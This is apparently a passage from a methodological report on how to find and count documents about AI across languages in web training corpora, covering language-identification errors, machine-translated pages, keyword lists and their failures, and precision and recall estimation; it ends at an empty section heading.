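Text with a correct language label can also be damaged. In *SomaliWeb v1*, Dahir (2026) examined the Somali part of HPLT 2.0 after HPLT's own cleaning. About 17% of the documents were exact duplicates, and a repair program changed characters in 56% of the documents that passed his first filters. One changed character was enough to count, so many of these documents may have had only minor damage, but a search will miss a term if one of its letters is garbled.

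Dahir also compared three identifiers on 200 short texts, 40 of them in Somali. On the Somali texts, langdetect, the oldest, scored 0.88 (1 is perfect), GlotLID scored 0.83 and an older fastText model scored 0.14. The sample is too small to show whether langdetect or GlotLID is better, but it is large enough to rule out the fastText model. A researcher can run a test like this in an afternoon for any language if a speaker is willing to help.

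### Pages that are machine translations

Text can be in the language its label says but have been translated from another. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for such text by checking how many languages the same sentence appears in. They started with sentence pairs that other researchers had matched in Common Crawl by converting sentences to vectors and looking for close neighbours across languages. They then joined pairs that shared a sentence, so that an English–Spanish pair and an English–Portuguese pair with the same English sentence became a group of three. The resulting groups contain 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

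Thompson and colleagues found that 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had a match in at least one other language. The matches include originals and human translations, so these figures don't estimate how much English or French is machine-translated. The evidence for machine translation is indirect. Sentences that appeared in more languages had steadily lower automatic quality scores, with those in eight or more languages scoring about six points lower than those in two. Few people would pay humans to translate a dull article into eight languages. In the ten smallest languages, a matched sentence appeared in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten largest. Thompson and colleagues infer that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in small languages that translation software supports.

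Some kinds of English text are translated more than others. Linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, and the share labelled "conversation and opinion" rose from 22.5% for sentences found in two languages to 40.1% for those found in eight or more. Thompson and colleagues looked up a hundred sentences from this second group, and most came from low-effort articles with advice on things like being taken more seriously at work. They suspect that publishers write these articles in English and translate them in bulk to earn advertising money. The share about computers and electronics was similar in both groups (3.7% and 3.5%), so technology text was not especially prone to mass translation when the pages were crawled, between 2017 and 2020. That may have changed since ChatGPT gave such publishers a new subject and a better tool for producing articles.

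Newer translations are harder to spot. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, tested whether detectors could tell if a person or a machine had translated a single passage, without seeing the original. They describe three large language models from 2025 as good at recognising human translations and poor at catching machine ones. The Swahili results are worse than this description suggests. On formal Swahili text, Claude Opus 4 flagged 27% of the machine translations as machine-made, but also 23% of the human ones. GPT-5 flagged 14% and 25%, so it flagged human translations at a higher rate than machine ones. The models did somewhat better on conversational Swahili, flagging 37–46% of machine translations and 17–23% of human ones.

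Classifiers trained for the task did better, particularly on passages of several sentences. On such passages in Swahili, they scored between 62% and 84%, where guessing would score 50%. But the Swahili tests used only translation systems whose output the classifiers had been trained on. Yemanberhan and colleagues also tested unfamiliar systems in English and Spanish, and the share of machine translations caught in longer passages fell by 6 to 12 percentage points.

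For a study of portrayal, it is more useful to know whether a text has an English original than whether it was machine-translated, because a human translation of an American article also carries American views of AI. Searching for a matching English document tests this more directly than even a perfect machine-translation detector would.

### Why translations make languages look alike

Suppose 20% of English documents about AI are unfavourable, while among documents that Swahili speakers wrote themselves the figure is 40%. If 60% of the AI-related documents labelled Swahili are translations from English, and these are as unfavourable as English documents generally, the measured Swahili figure is

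0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 40% = 28%.

The real gap is 20 points, but the measured gap is 8. In general, if a share *t* of the documents comes from English, the measured gap is (1 − *t*) times the real one. Mislabelled text also shrinks the measured gap, so a Bosnian corpus that is mostly Serbian will seem to agree with a Serbian one.

The formula assumes that publishers translate a representative sample of English text, but Thompson and colleagues' results suggest they don't. Translation can therefore create a difference between languages as well as hide one. If publishers mainly translate cheerful lists of AI tools, for example, Swahili text will look more favourable to AI than English text even if Swahili writers are less favourable.

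Whether to remove translations depends on what the study is about. A study of how Swahili speakers write about AI should exclude them, while a study of the Swahili text a model trains on should keep them, because they are part of that text. Some developers add translations deliberately. Oepen and colleagues machine-translated high-quality English documents to make extra training text for underrepresented languages, and *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) presents a trillion-token pretraining collection translated across 36 languages. Reporting figures with and without translations serves readers interested in either question.

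### Checks to run before measuring portrayal

The most useful check is to read a random sample in each language. Kreutzer and colleagues found that reading 100 sentences can be enough to reveal serious problems, even if the reader isn't fluent. In one collection, non-speakers agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time about whether a line was usable. But telling Bosnian from Serbian, or natural Czech from unnatural Czech, requires a fluent reader, and preferably two.

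A sample of 100 gives only a rough error rate. If none of the 100 documents is in the wrong language, the true rate could still be about 3%. If ten are, the true rate is probably between 5% and 18%. A second sample drawn only from the AI-related documents is important because an identifier that works well on a language's news or sermons may do worse on its technology pages.

The next check is to list the websites that supply the most documents. In up to 25 of HPLT 3.0's languages, more than half the documents come from biblical sites. Country domains also help, since a "Bosnian" corpus full of .rs addresses is probably Serbian. Oepen and colleagues also list each language's most common phrases, which exposed betting and adult content that a small sample could miss.

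Running a second identifier and reading the documents on which the two disagree is an easy way to find errors. Keeping only the documents on which they agree is riskier. On a set of Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter users, GlotLID and the new OpenLID never both gave the correct label, so that rule would have discarded every user that either one labelled correctly. Automatically removing odd-looking documents carries a similar risk. *DCAD-2000* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2025) scores each document on features that include the identifier's confidence and how predictable the text is to a model trained on that language's Wikipedia, and removes the outliers. In a language whose Wikipedia has little about technology, the outliers could include the articles about AI. Reading some of the removed documents would show whether they do.

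Detecting translations calls for checking the original web page as well as the extracted text. Thompson and colleagues report that the ParaCrawl team, which built a collection of translated web text, used simple rules to recognise common translation plug-ins. Those rules removed most of the sentence pairs collected in small languages that translation software supports. For pages without traces of a plug-in, a researcher can take a few hundred AI-related documents per language, search for English counterparts, and use the share with a match as a minimum estimate of *t*.

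## Finding documents about AI in many languages

The quickest way to find documents about AI is to search for words such as "AI", "artificial intelligence" and "chatbot". For other languages, a researcher can search with a machine translation of the English list. The translated lists often fail badly, and a researcher who can't read the results is unlikely to notice.

### How translated keywords fail

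The abbreviation "AI" causes the most trouble because many searches ignore capitalization and "ai" is an ordinary word in several languages. Switching to the local abbreviation doesn't always help.

| Language | Full term | Abbreviation | What else a search that ignores capitals can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | intelligenza artificiale | IA or AI | *ai*, "to the" |
| Vietnamese | trí tuệ nhân tạo | AI | *ai*, "who" |
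| Portuguese | inteligência artificial | IA | *ia*, "was going", and *ai*, "ouch", if the list keeps the English form |
| French | intelligence artificielle | IA | *ai* in *j'ai*, "I have", if the list keeps the English form |
| Spanish | inteligencia artificial | IA | *IA* for *inseminación artificial* |
| Hungarian | mesterséges intelligencia | MI | *mi*, "we" or "what" |
| German | künstliche Intelligenz | KI | *Ki*, the life energy of martial arts |
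| Russian | искусственный интеллект | ИИ | the end of *России*, "of Russia", if the search matches parts of words |

Searching for whole words still matches the French *j'ai*, because most search tools treat the apostrophe as a word break. Requiring capitals removes most of the false matches in the table, but it keeps the Spanish pages about cattle breeding and headlines in capitals, such as AI LÀ TRIỆU PHÚ, the title of Vietnam's version of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* A safer rule accepts the abbreviation only in documents that also contain the full term or an unambiguous name such as ChatGPT, though this misses short posts that use the abbreviation alone.

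The full terms are safer, but in many languages their endings change. Finnish *tekoäly* ("artificial intelligence") also appears as *tekoälyn*, *tekoälyä* and *tekoälyssä*. Searching for any word that begins with *tekoäly* finds them all, but the same kind of search for *koneoppiminen* ("machine learning") misses forms such as *koneoppimisen*, where the stem changes. Turkish adds endings to *yapay zekâ*, as in *yapay zekânın* ("of artificial intelligence"), and many writers leave out the circumflex. In Russian both words of the term change, so a search for the dictionary form misses *искусственного интеллекта*. A lemmatizer, a program that reduces words to their dictionary forms, handles most of these changes in languages that have a good one.

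Chinese and Japanese don't separate words with spaces. In Python, a whole-word search for "AI" misses 使用AI技术 ("using AI technology") because the software treats the neighbouring Chinese characters as part of the same word. Searching for the full term as a string of characters works if the list of search terms includes the right one. Writers in mainland China use 人工智能 and writers in Taiwan use 人工智慧, so a list with only the mainland term would miss most Taiwanese pages about AI. Converting between simplified and traditional characters doesn't turn one term into the other, because the two terms contain different words for "intelligence".

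Translators also choose the wrong sense when they see a word without its context. Lind, Eberl and colleagues (2019), in *When the Journey Is as Important as the Goal*, machine-translated keywords about migration into six languages. "Patient", meant in the hospital sense, became the German *geduldig*, which means able to wait calmly, and "unions" lost its connection with workers. Many AI keywords carry the same risk. "Agent", for example, becomes *agente* in Spanish, which is also a common word for a police officer.

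### A blocklist built for English

The filtered model in the alignment pretraining experiment depended on a keyword list, which the paper's appendix describes. Tice and colleagues compiled 685 terms in nine categories and searched the full text of each document for them, ignoring capitalization.

| Category | Terms | Examples | Flags a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, RLHF, transformer | alone |
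| Fictional AI characters | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet, GLaDOS | alone |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | alone |
| AI developers | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind | alone |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | ai, robot, autonomous system | with a term from a category below |
| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates, deceives | with an entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, misaligned, evil | with an entity |
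| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | with an entity |
| Existential-risk terms | 33 | existential risk, extinction | with an entity |

A single mention of a fictional character is enough, so a fond essay about *2001: A Space Odyssey* would count because it names HAL 9000. The "negative sentiment" part of the list is also crude, because it requires only an entity and a negative word somewhere in the same document. It could therefore match a review that praises a robot vacuum cleaner and, ten paragraphs later, warns about dangerous stairs.

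The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. These figures include documents about other subjects, so they don't measure how much web text is about AI. One of the most common triggers was "agents" paired with "risk", and many insurance websites contain both words. Another was "MI" with "risk". MI presumably stands for machine intelligence here, but doctors use it for myocardial infarction (heart attack). "Transformer" also matches pages about electrical substations. One published example of a flagged document is an extract from a podcast transcript. It is mostly an advert for a networking course, followed by a remark about conflict with "another intelligent human-like species". The extract never mentions AI, although the rest of the episode may have.

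If AI-related documents made up 1% of the text, for example, at most 11% of what the list flagged would be about AI. Filtering left 453.5 billion of the 500 billion tokens, so the list flagged 9.3% of tokens. It probably flagged a smaller share of documents, because long documents have more chances to contain both halves of a pair.

Tice and colleagues accepted these errors because they wanted to remove nearly all negative portrayals of AI, and replacing some harmless pages about insurance did little damage to that experiment. They aimed to catch all 230 documents they had labelled as depicting AI or other intelligent entities in conflict with people, while flagging under 10% of the training data. But those documents came mainly from web pages with science-fiction terms and from collections of writing about AI safety. Because the list was designed to catch these documents, its recall on them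 is weak evidence of its recall on other text, such as local newspaper articles about chatbots in schools.

A more serious problem for measuring stance is that the list flags documents containing "AI" and "dangerous" but not documents containing "AI" alone. Suppose two columns about AI are identical except that one calls it dangerous and the other calls it useful. If both use the word "AI" but none of the 221 terms that flag a document on their own, only the column calling AI dangerous enters the sample. The sample would then look more hostile to AI than the corpus it came from.

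### Rebuilding the list in another language

Translating the 685 terms would not be enough. The 303 negative verbs, adjectives and nouns would need all their inflected forms, and a Finnish verb has dozens. Some terms would also match unrelated pages. "Skynet" in Chinese is 天网, which is also the name of a police camera network and of a campaign to catch corrupt officials who have fled abroad. In Malay, "MIRI" would match pages about Miri, a city in Malaysian Borneo.

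Other terms have no equivalent on the English list, so translating it would miss them. A Chinese list needs developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, and for a Japanese list, researchers have to decide whether to include Astro Boy and Doraemon. Both are friendly robots, whereas the fictional characters on the English list were included because they turn on people. Researchers have to decide whether fictional robots belong in the study at all and then apply that decision in every language.

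The share of text that a list flags depends on how long the list is and how ambiguous its words are. If a Hungarian version flagged 15% of Hungarian text, the difference from the English 9.30% could easily come from the word *mi*. Readers of each language need to label a set of documents before the figures from that language's version can be interpreted.

### Lists by native speakers, and how much they help

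Instead of translating the lists, researchers can have native speakers write them. Lind and colleagues describe how the INFOCORE project did this in nine languages for texts about conflict. Native speakers first read samples in their own language and noted the relevant concepts and keywords. The team then compared the concepts across languages, revised the lists together, and checked for ambiguous words. If speakers of one language found a concept the others had overlooked, the others could look for words for it in their own languages.

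Lind and colleagues tested whether having native speakers check keyword lists makes a measurable difference. They took 925 news articles about migration in each of seven languages (English, Spanish, German, Swedish, Polish, Hungarian and Romanian), and native speakers marked which articles discussed the economy, jobs, welfare or security. The researchers then gathered 9,487 keywords from existing English lists and from party manifestos in all seven languages, and machine-translated each keyword into the languages where it was missing. A check in English cut these to 1,985 per language, and native speakers then removed another 2–8%. The researchers built 776 lists that differed in where the words came from, whether they were machine-translated, and whether a native speaker had checked them.

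Machine translation raised recall slightly, lowered precision slightly and left F1 unchanged. Checking by native speakers raised precision, lowered recall and improved F1 overall (the standardised effects were +0.46 on precision, −0.62 on recall and +0.16 on F1). The speakers removed only a few words, but they were looking for ones likely to disrupt the analysis. These were probably common words that matched a large share of the articles, which would explain the large drop in recall.

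This is some reassurance about translated lists, but less than the unchanged F1 suggests. Most of the lists were poor, with an average precision of 0.32, so the comparison was partly between poor translated lists and poor native ones. Even the best lists had F1 scores ranging from 0.25 (economy in Hungarian) to 0.78 (security in Hungarian). Average scores were lower in all six other languages than in English. Every article was already about migration, so the comparison didn't test whether the keywords could find relevant documents among unrelated ones, such as recipes and football reports, where *ai* and *mi* produce most of their false matches.

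In the same study, translating the articles into English and searching with English keywords worked slightly better than translating the keywords. Lind and colleagues suggest this is because a mistranslated keyword affects the whole search, while a mistranslated word in an article affects only that article. Translating all 428 million German documents in FineWeb2 would be very expensive, but translating a random sample is feasible.

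Comparing methods across languages is hard when the documents also differ. *Selecting Relevant Documents for Multilingual Content Analysis* (2023) avoids this problem by using European Parliament debates, which exist in parallel versions in many languages. If a method finds a speech in the Danish version but misses it in the Greek one, the method must work differently in the two languages, because the content is the same. The same test would work for AI with debates about AI regulation, although parliamentary speeches use the full, formal terms more than forum posts do.

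### Expanding a list from the text itself

Native speakers can't think of every useful word either. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, asked 43 people, mostly politics students, for keywords that would pick out tweets about Obamacare from 10,000 tweets containing "healthcare". The median person listed eight words. Together they listed 149 different words, 66% of which were each suggested by only one person, and no two people gave the same list. Yet almost all the words were recognisably relevant. Because people are much better at recognising keywords than recalling them, King and colleagues designed a method in which software proposes words and a person picks from them.

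For Korean text about AI, the steps would be:

1. Collect a reference set of documents that are almost certainly about AI, such as those with the full term 인공지능 in the title.
2. Collect a search set of other Korean documents, some of which are probably about AI.
3. Train several classifiers to tell the two sets apart, then run them on the search set. Documents that a classifier wrongly assigns to the reference set resemble documents about AI.
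4. Rank the words in the search set by how well they separate these AI-like documents from the rest.
5. Show the ranked words to a Korean speaker, who adds the good ones to the search. Then repeat.

The ranking in step 4 uses four counts. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of AI-like and other documents that contain a word, and *c* and *d* the numbers of AI-like and other documents that don't. With the settings that King and colleagues used, the word's score is proportional to

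[*a*! *b*! / (*a* + *b* + 1)!] × [*c*! *d*! / (*c* + *d* + 1)!].

With four documents of each kind, a word that appears in all the AI-like documents and none of the others scores 1/25, while a word that appears in two of each scores 1/900 because it doesn't help distinguish the two kinds. Words concentrated in the other documents go on a second list, which helps exclude false matches such as documents about cattle breeding.

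King and colleagues tested a single run of the method, without human help, on tweets about the Boston Marathon bombings. Its top 145 words had about the same recall as the 145 words that 43 people had come up with, and much higher precision. They also used the method on Chinese posts about a political scandal, where it found homophones and initials that people were using to evade censors and that no translator would have supplied.

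The Boston test was easier than finding documents about AI in a web corpus, because about 30% of the search set was relevant. When King and colleagues reduced that share to 1%, precision fell quickly after the first few words on the list. Documents about AI may well make up less than 1% of a general crawl. Starting from a narrower search set, such as pages from technology and business sites, would help, but the list would include fewer of the words people use for AI elsewhere.

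### Searching by meaning, and deciding what is about AI

An embedding model converts a passage into a vector, and a multilingual one is trained to give similar vectors to passages with similar meanings in different languages. A researcher embeds a short description of what counts as text about AI, embeds each passage in the documents, and ranks the passages by their cosine similarity to the description, which measures how closely the two vectors align in direction. This method can find an essay about "machines that think" that contains none of the keywords, and it doesn't need lists of the keywords' inflected forms.

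The scores aren't necessarily comparable between languages. If Thai passages tend to score lower than German ones, a single cut-off will retrieve less Thai text about AI even when there is as much of it. Researchers therefore need to set the cut-off separately for each language, using labelled documents. The wording of the description also matters, since "the dangers of AI" would rank unfavourable documents highest.

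Researchers can use *NeuCLIRBench* (2025) to test a multilingual search system before relying on it. It contains about ten million Chinese, Persian and Russian news articles from Common Crawl, with judgments of which articles are relevant to which queries. It also includes English machine translations of all the articles, so researchers can compare searching the originals with searching the translations. A system that does well on news articles may do worse on forums and product pages.

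Keywords and embeddings also return documents that only mention AI in passing, so the last step is to classify whether AI is a main subject of each document. The classifier can be a multilingual model trained on a few thousand labelled documents, or a large language model with written instructions. Either way, people first need to agree on borderline cases, such as an article about driverless cars that never says "AI", or a review of *The Terminator*. One workable rule is to count AI as a main subject if the document would lose its point without the passages about AI.

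Tice and colleagues suggest several filtering stages and trained classifiers as improvements on their keyword list. In a separate analysis, they used GPT-5.1 to filter documents that the list had flagged. This sequence makes it possible to use a broad keyword list, because the classifier removes most of the false matches, but it can't recover documents that the keywords missed. Running the classifier on a random sample of the whole corpus avoids that problem. If 1% of documents are about AI, a sample of a million will contain about 10,000 of them.

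### Estimating precision and recall in each language

Precision is easy to estimate. Readers of the language take a random sample of the retrieved documents and count how many are about AI. If 240 out of 400 are, precision is 60%, give or take about five percentage points.

Recall is harder to measure because it depends on how many relevant documents the search missed. Estimating that number requires reading a sample of the documents the search didn't retrieve, and when AI-related documents are rare, almost all of that sample will be about something else.

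Stratified sampling reduces the work. The idea is to sort the unmatched documents by how likely they are to be about AI, using an embedding score or a rough classifier, and to sample the likeliest group much more heavily. Here is an invented example for ten million Turkish documents:

| Group | Documents | Read | About AI | Estimated total about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched by keywords | 200,000 | 400 | 240 | 120,000 |
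| Unmatched, high score | 100,000 | 500 | 40 | 8,000 |
| Unmatched, medium score | 700,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 2,100 |
| Unmatched, low score | 9,000,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

The keywords found an estimated 120,000 of 130,100 AI-related documents, so recall is about 92%. The groups were sampled at different rates, so each document read in the high-score group represents 200 documents, and each in the low-score group represents 3,000. Dividing 240 by the 283 AI-related documents in the sample would give an incorrect recall of 85% because it ignores these different rates.

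Readers looked at 4,500 unmatched documents in this example. A simple random sample would need roughly 30,000 to estimate the number of missed documents as precisely, provided the low-score group contains almost nothing about AI. Checking that condition still takes a large sample from the group, because finding no AI documents in 3,000 is compatible with a true rate of 0.1%. That rate would mean 9,000 more missed documents and would lower recall to 86%. These documents are quick to read, since a glance is usually enough to rule out an irrelevant one such as a recipe. At ten seconds each, 3,000 take a little over eight hours.

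A poor sorting score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because readers sample every group and the calculation weights each group by its size. The labelled documents must be separate from those used to build the keyword list, or the estimate will overstate how well the list works. The estimate must also be repeated in each language, since a search with 92% recall in Turkish may have 60% in Vietnamese. Researchers can then use the results to correct the counts of AI-related documents.

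### How the search can change the measured stance

Correct counts don't guarantee a fair sample. King and colleagues computed the average sentiment of the tweets retrieved by each of 43 keyword lists that people had written for the Boston bombings. The averages ranged from extremely negative to fairly positive, although everyone had received the same instructions and searched the same tweets. Lists with words about the attack retrieved tweets expressing horror, while lists with words about the community's response retrieved tweets expressing solidarity.

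The same thing can happen between languages. Suppose that in both Korean and Polish half the AI-related documents are technical and half are about films, and that 10% of the technical documents and 50% of the film ones are unfavourable to AI. The true figure is then 30% in both languages. Now suppose the Korean list contains mostly technical terms and finds 90% of the technical documents but only 30% of the film ones, while the Polish list is full of film robots and does the reverse. The measured figures are

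Korean: (0.9 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 20%

Polish: (0.3 × 10% + 0.9 × 50%) / (0.3 + 0.9) = 40%.

The two languages don't differ, but they appear to be 20 points apart. Comparing overall recall would not reveal the problem, because both lists have a recall of 60%.

Single words can also skew a sample, because people choose words that fit their opinions. King and colleagues point out that American supporters of "gay marriage" came to call it "marriage equality", so a search for either phrase alone gets a skewed sample. In writing about AI, campaigners against autonomous weapons often call them "killer robots", a phrase that defence companies avoid. A list of search terms that has this phrase in German but only the technical term in Japanese will make German text look more hostile. Vocabulary also changes over time, so a list built from recent articles about chatbots may miss a 2015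 article about "deep learning".

The best way to check whether the search biases the result is to compare the stance of the documents it retrieved with that of the documents it missed, which readers have already found while estimating recall. If the stances differ, the search is biasing the result, and weighting the two groups by size corrects for it. With only about forty missed documents, as in the Turkish example, the margin of error is about 15 points, so only a large difference would show. A second check is to repeat the whole analysis with a minimal list of search terms, containing only the full term and its unambiguous abbreviations in each language. If a gap between two languages disappears when terms such as the names of film robots are removed, the search probably caused it.

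## Which languages contribute most text about AI

English almost certainly contributes more text about AI to open training corpora than any other language, because they contain so much English. The language with the highest proportion of its text about AI is apparently still unknown. Suppose that 1% of the 18 billion English documents in HPLT 3.0 and 3% of its 49 million Finnish ones were about AI. English would contribute 180 million documents about AI and Finnish about 1.5 million, even though AI would be three times as prominent in Finnish.

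The total amount of text about AI in each language matters most if a model pools what it learns across languages. The share of a language's text that is about AI better indicates how prominent the topic is in what people write in that language.

### Correcting the counts

A keyword search gives the matched share, which is the proportion of documents that contain the search terms. Multiplying it by precision removes the false matches, and dividing by recall adds back the documents that the search missed:

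true share = matched share × precision / recall

AI-related documents = documents in the corpus × true share

These corrections can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

| | Matched share | Precision | Recall | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 2.0% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.0% |
| Language B | 1.5% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.7% |

The share of documents that the search matched was a third higher in language A than in language B. But the search missed half of B's AI-related documents, and the true share is higher in B. If A has 200 million documents and B has 100 million, A still has more AI-related documents in total, with 4 million compared to B's 2.7 million.

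Recall is usually the least certain number in the formula. If B's recall is between 0.4 and 0.6, its true share is between 2.3% and 3.4%, still above A's. If it were 0.7, B's share would be 1.9%, about the same as A's. Precision and recall measured on documents can correct a share of documents, but not a share of tokens, because long documents are more likely to match.

### What corpus sizes imply

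A language with fewer documents than English can supply more AI-related documents only if a larger share of its documents is about AI. The table shows how many times as large as English's that share would have to be in four collections, calculated from the document counts of Oepen and colleagues.

| Collection | Spanish | French | All other languages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPLT 3.0 | 25 | 30 | 1.6 |
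| FineWeb with FineWeb2 | 54 | 67 | 4.8 |
| HPLT 2.0 | 8.7 | 11 | 0.72 |
| MADLAD-400 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 0.71 |

If 2% of English documents in HPLT 3.0 were about AI, half of the Spanish documents would have to be about AI to match the English count. In the FineWeb pair, Spanish could not match English, because the required share would be over 100%.

Uneven deduplication exaggerates English's lead in the first two rows but not in HPLT 2.0, where the multiple for Spanish is 8.7, close to the 8.3 implied by W3Techs' website shares. The multiple for Spanish in evenly processed data is therefore probably closer to 9 than to 50. It would still be surprising if Spanish writers gave AI nine times as much attention as English writers do.

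The order below English is much less certain. *DAiSy* (2026), a paper on selecting training data, gives sizes for six languages in a recent version of FineWeb2, including 636 million documents for Chinese and 496 million for German. German would have more documents about AI than Chinese if the share of its documents about AI were 1.3 times as high, and a difference in recall like the one between languages A and B could easily create or hide a gap of that size. The gap between the two languages is wider in tokens, with 888 billion for Chinese and 404 billion for German. German would therefore need 2.2 times the Chinese share to supply more tokens about AI, assuming AI-related documents are of typical length for their language.

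Whether English supplies more text about AI than all other languages combined depends mainly on the corpus. In HPLT 2.0, the other languages would supply more even if the average share of their text that is about AI were a quarter lower than English's. In the FineWeb pair, that share would have to be almost five times as high as English's for them to supply more.

### The published counts are mostly in English

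A limited search found no published count of AI-related documents by language for any web corpus or news archive. The search did not cover Wikipedia or the news databases GDELT and Media Cloud, where such counts may exist.

The closest figure for a training corpus comes from Tice and colleagues, whose keyword list flagged 9.30% of English pretraining data. This share includes all text that matched the list, whether or not it is about AI. If recall were 0.9, the true share would be about 1% at a precision of 0.1 and about 5% at a precision of 0.5.

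News studies usually report a number of articles. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, covers 371,312 newspaper articles containing at least one term from a list that includes "bot", "big data" and "autonomous vehicle". *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers 24,827 articles about large language models, published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023. The first count is fifteen times the second, but the studies used different search terms and sources, so the ratio is weak evidence of how much attention AI received. Neither count comes with the total number of articles in the same sources, which a researcher would need to calculate a share.

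Both studies kept only English articles. Although their title includes the word "global", Xian and colleagues removed articles in other languages from their initial 38,199, along with duplicates and false matches. Many of the false matches occurred because some language models, such as Google's PaLM, have names that are also ordinary words. The team then required each model's name to appear with its company's name, and later set aside about another 10% of the articles as only loosely related to generative AI.

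Raw search results can be even further from the final count. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) used Google to search 18 popular English-language news sites and retrieved 15,539 articles. Of these, 4,827 were duplicates or near-duplicates, and another 4,525 didn't mention AI in their text (the term was only in the page's code, for example). The final set has 5,846 articles, 38% of those retrieved.

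Some sources count news events rather than articles. OECD's *Event Registry data*, a methodological note on the AI news shown at OECD.AI, defines a news event as a collection of articles covering the same news. A story that 200 newspapers reprint would count once. Article counts and event counts could therefore rank two languages differently if newspapers in one language reprint each other more.

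### Counting in a news archive

*Infini-News*, the index of Common Crawl's news archive, makes it feasible to count AI terms in news by language. Its search uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "ChatGPT" are therefore next to each other in the list, and the software can count them by finding only the first and last. A typical search of all 1.357 billion articles takes a few milliseconds.

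The paper illustrates the method with nine searches over two days in June 2022, none of them for AI. The searches found 10,555 articles containing "Bitcoin" and 10,874 containing "climate change". These two figures aren't comparable, because writers in many languages use the word "Bitcoin", while "climate change" is English. Writers in many languages also use "ChatGPT", so counting it would be an easy first comparison between languages. The count would miss articles that spell the name in another script and almost everything published before the product existed.

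A fuller count needs several adjustments:

- *Articles instead of occurrences.* The index counts every occurrence of a term, so an article that uses "ChatGPT" thirty times adds thirty. It also links each occurrence to an article, which lets a researcher count the articles.
- *Partial words.* The index matches any run of characters, which suits Chinese, but a search for "AI" also finds "AIDS" and "TAIWAN".
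- *Duplicates.* The archive keeps every copy of a news agency story. Whether to remove them depends on whether the study measures what newspapers printed or how many different texts they produced.
- *Missing publishers.* The crawler finds articles through news feeds and site maps and can't read paywalled ones, so the archive omits some major newspapers.

The number of matching articles then has to be divided by the total number of articles in the language to give its AI share. *Infini-News* has 507 million articles in English, 135 million in Spanish, 88 million in Russian, 85 million in German and 71 million in Italian, but only 16 million in Chinese. Spanish would supply more AI news than English if its AI share were 3.8 times as high, whereas it would need 25 times English's share to supply more AI documents in HPLT 3.0. Chinese news would need 32 times English's share. A ranking of languages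 by AI news is therefore a poor substitute for a ranking by AI-related web text.

For small languages, even the number of articles is uncertain. One language identifier labelled 8,035 articles as Javanese and another labelled 49,112. If both sets included the same 500 articles about AI, AI's share of Javanese news would be 6.2% by the first identifier and 1.0% by the second.

*Infini-News* also assigns a country to 83% of articles, using evidence such as web addresses and publishers' stated locations. In a test on 225 websites, 89% of the assigned countries were correct. The country labels are particularly useful for Spanish, because a single figure for the language combines newspapers from Spain, Argentina, Mexico and many other countries.

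### Counting with document descriptions

Another approach is to have a language model describe every document. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small models to read a document in any of 57 languages and fill in 18 fields, including its type, business sector and educational value. They have released over three billion of these annotations, covering English and 14 other European languages.

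None of the fields records whether a document is about AI. The business sector field has 37 options, none of which is AI, and an article about chatbots in schools could go under education or software.

The most promising field is a one-sentence English description of the document, whatever the document's language. Idahl and colleagues added it so that English speakers could look through datasets in languages they can't read. A researcher could search these descriptions for "AI", "chatbot" and similar terms, using the same English list for Finnish, German and Spanish documents. This avoids the trouble with word endings and ambiguous abbreviations such as Hungarian *MI*. The descriptions should normally be under 100 characters and name the main topic, so they will often leave out passing mentions of AI. They could also leave out AI when it is important to the document. For example, an article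 about software that reads X-rays might be described as "News report on a hospital's new cancer screening programme."

Nobody has published how often this happens, because Idahl and colleagues excluded the descriptions from their evaluation. They tested the other 17 fields on 3,000 documents, using labels from Google's Gemini-3-Pro as the reference. The best-known version of their model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 0.779 for agreement, where 1 is perfect. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that the model and the reference may share errors that human readers would catch, because large language models also produced nearly all of the training labels.

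Accuracy may also vary by language. About 35% of the training documents were in English, compared with 4% each in German and Spanish and under 1% in Finnish. If the descriptions of Finnish documents omit AI more often, Finnish will appear to have less text about AI than it does. Readers still need to check a sample of the original documents in each language.

The released annotations have a further limitation for comparisons with English, as this list of the five most relevant collections shows:

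| Collection | Languages | Documents annotated |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb2 | German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish, Finnish | 1,633 million |
| HPLT 3.0 | German, Finnish | 695 million |
| FinePDFs | English and 14 other European languages | 365 million |
| Nemotron-CC | English | 156 million |
| finewiki (Wikipedia) | several | 43 million |

The ordinary English web pages come from the part of Nemotron-CC, an English corpus made from Common Crawl, that its developers rated as high quality. Comparing them with all the Spanish pages in FineWeb2 would mix the effect of language with that of the quality selection. FinePDFs allows a fairer comparison because its text in every language comes from PDF files, but PDFs differ a lot from web pages. For example, the model rated 21.4% of German PDFs as excellent quality, against 2.4% of German documents in FineWeb2. The Wikipedia annotations could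 be used to make a first count of AI-related encyclopedia articles by language.

A researcher can also run the model on new text. Idahl and colleagues estimate that this takes about 10.3 GPU-hours per million documents on an H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. At that rate, annotating all 2.16 billion pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 snapshot would take about 22,000 GPU-hours. A random sample of 100,000 documents per language would give a sampling error of about 0.06 percentage points either way on a share of 1%. One chip could process the samples for all 57 languages in under three days, though finding people to check the results would take much longer.

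### Why the snapshot date matters

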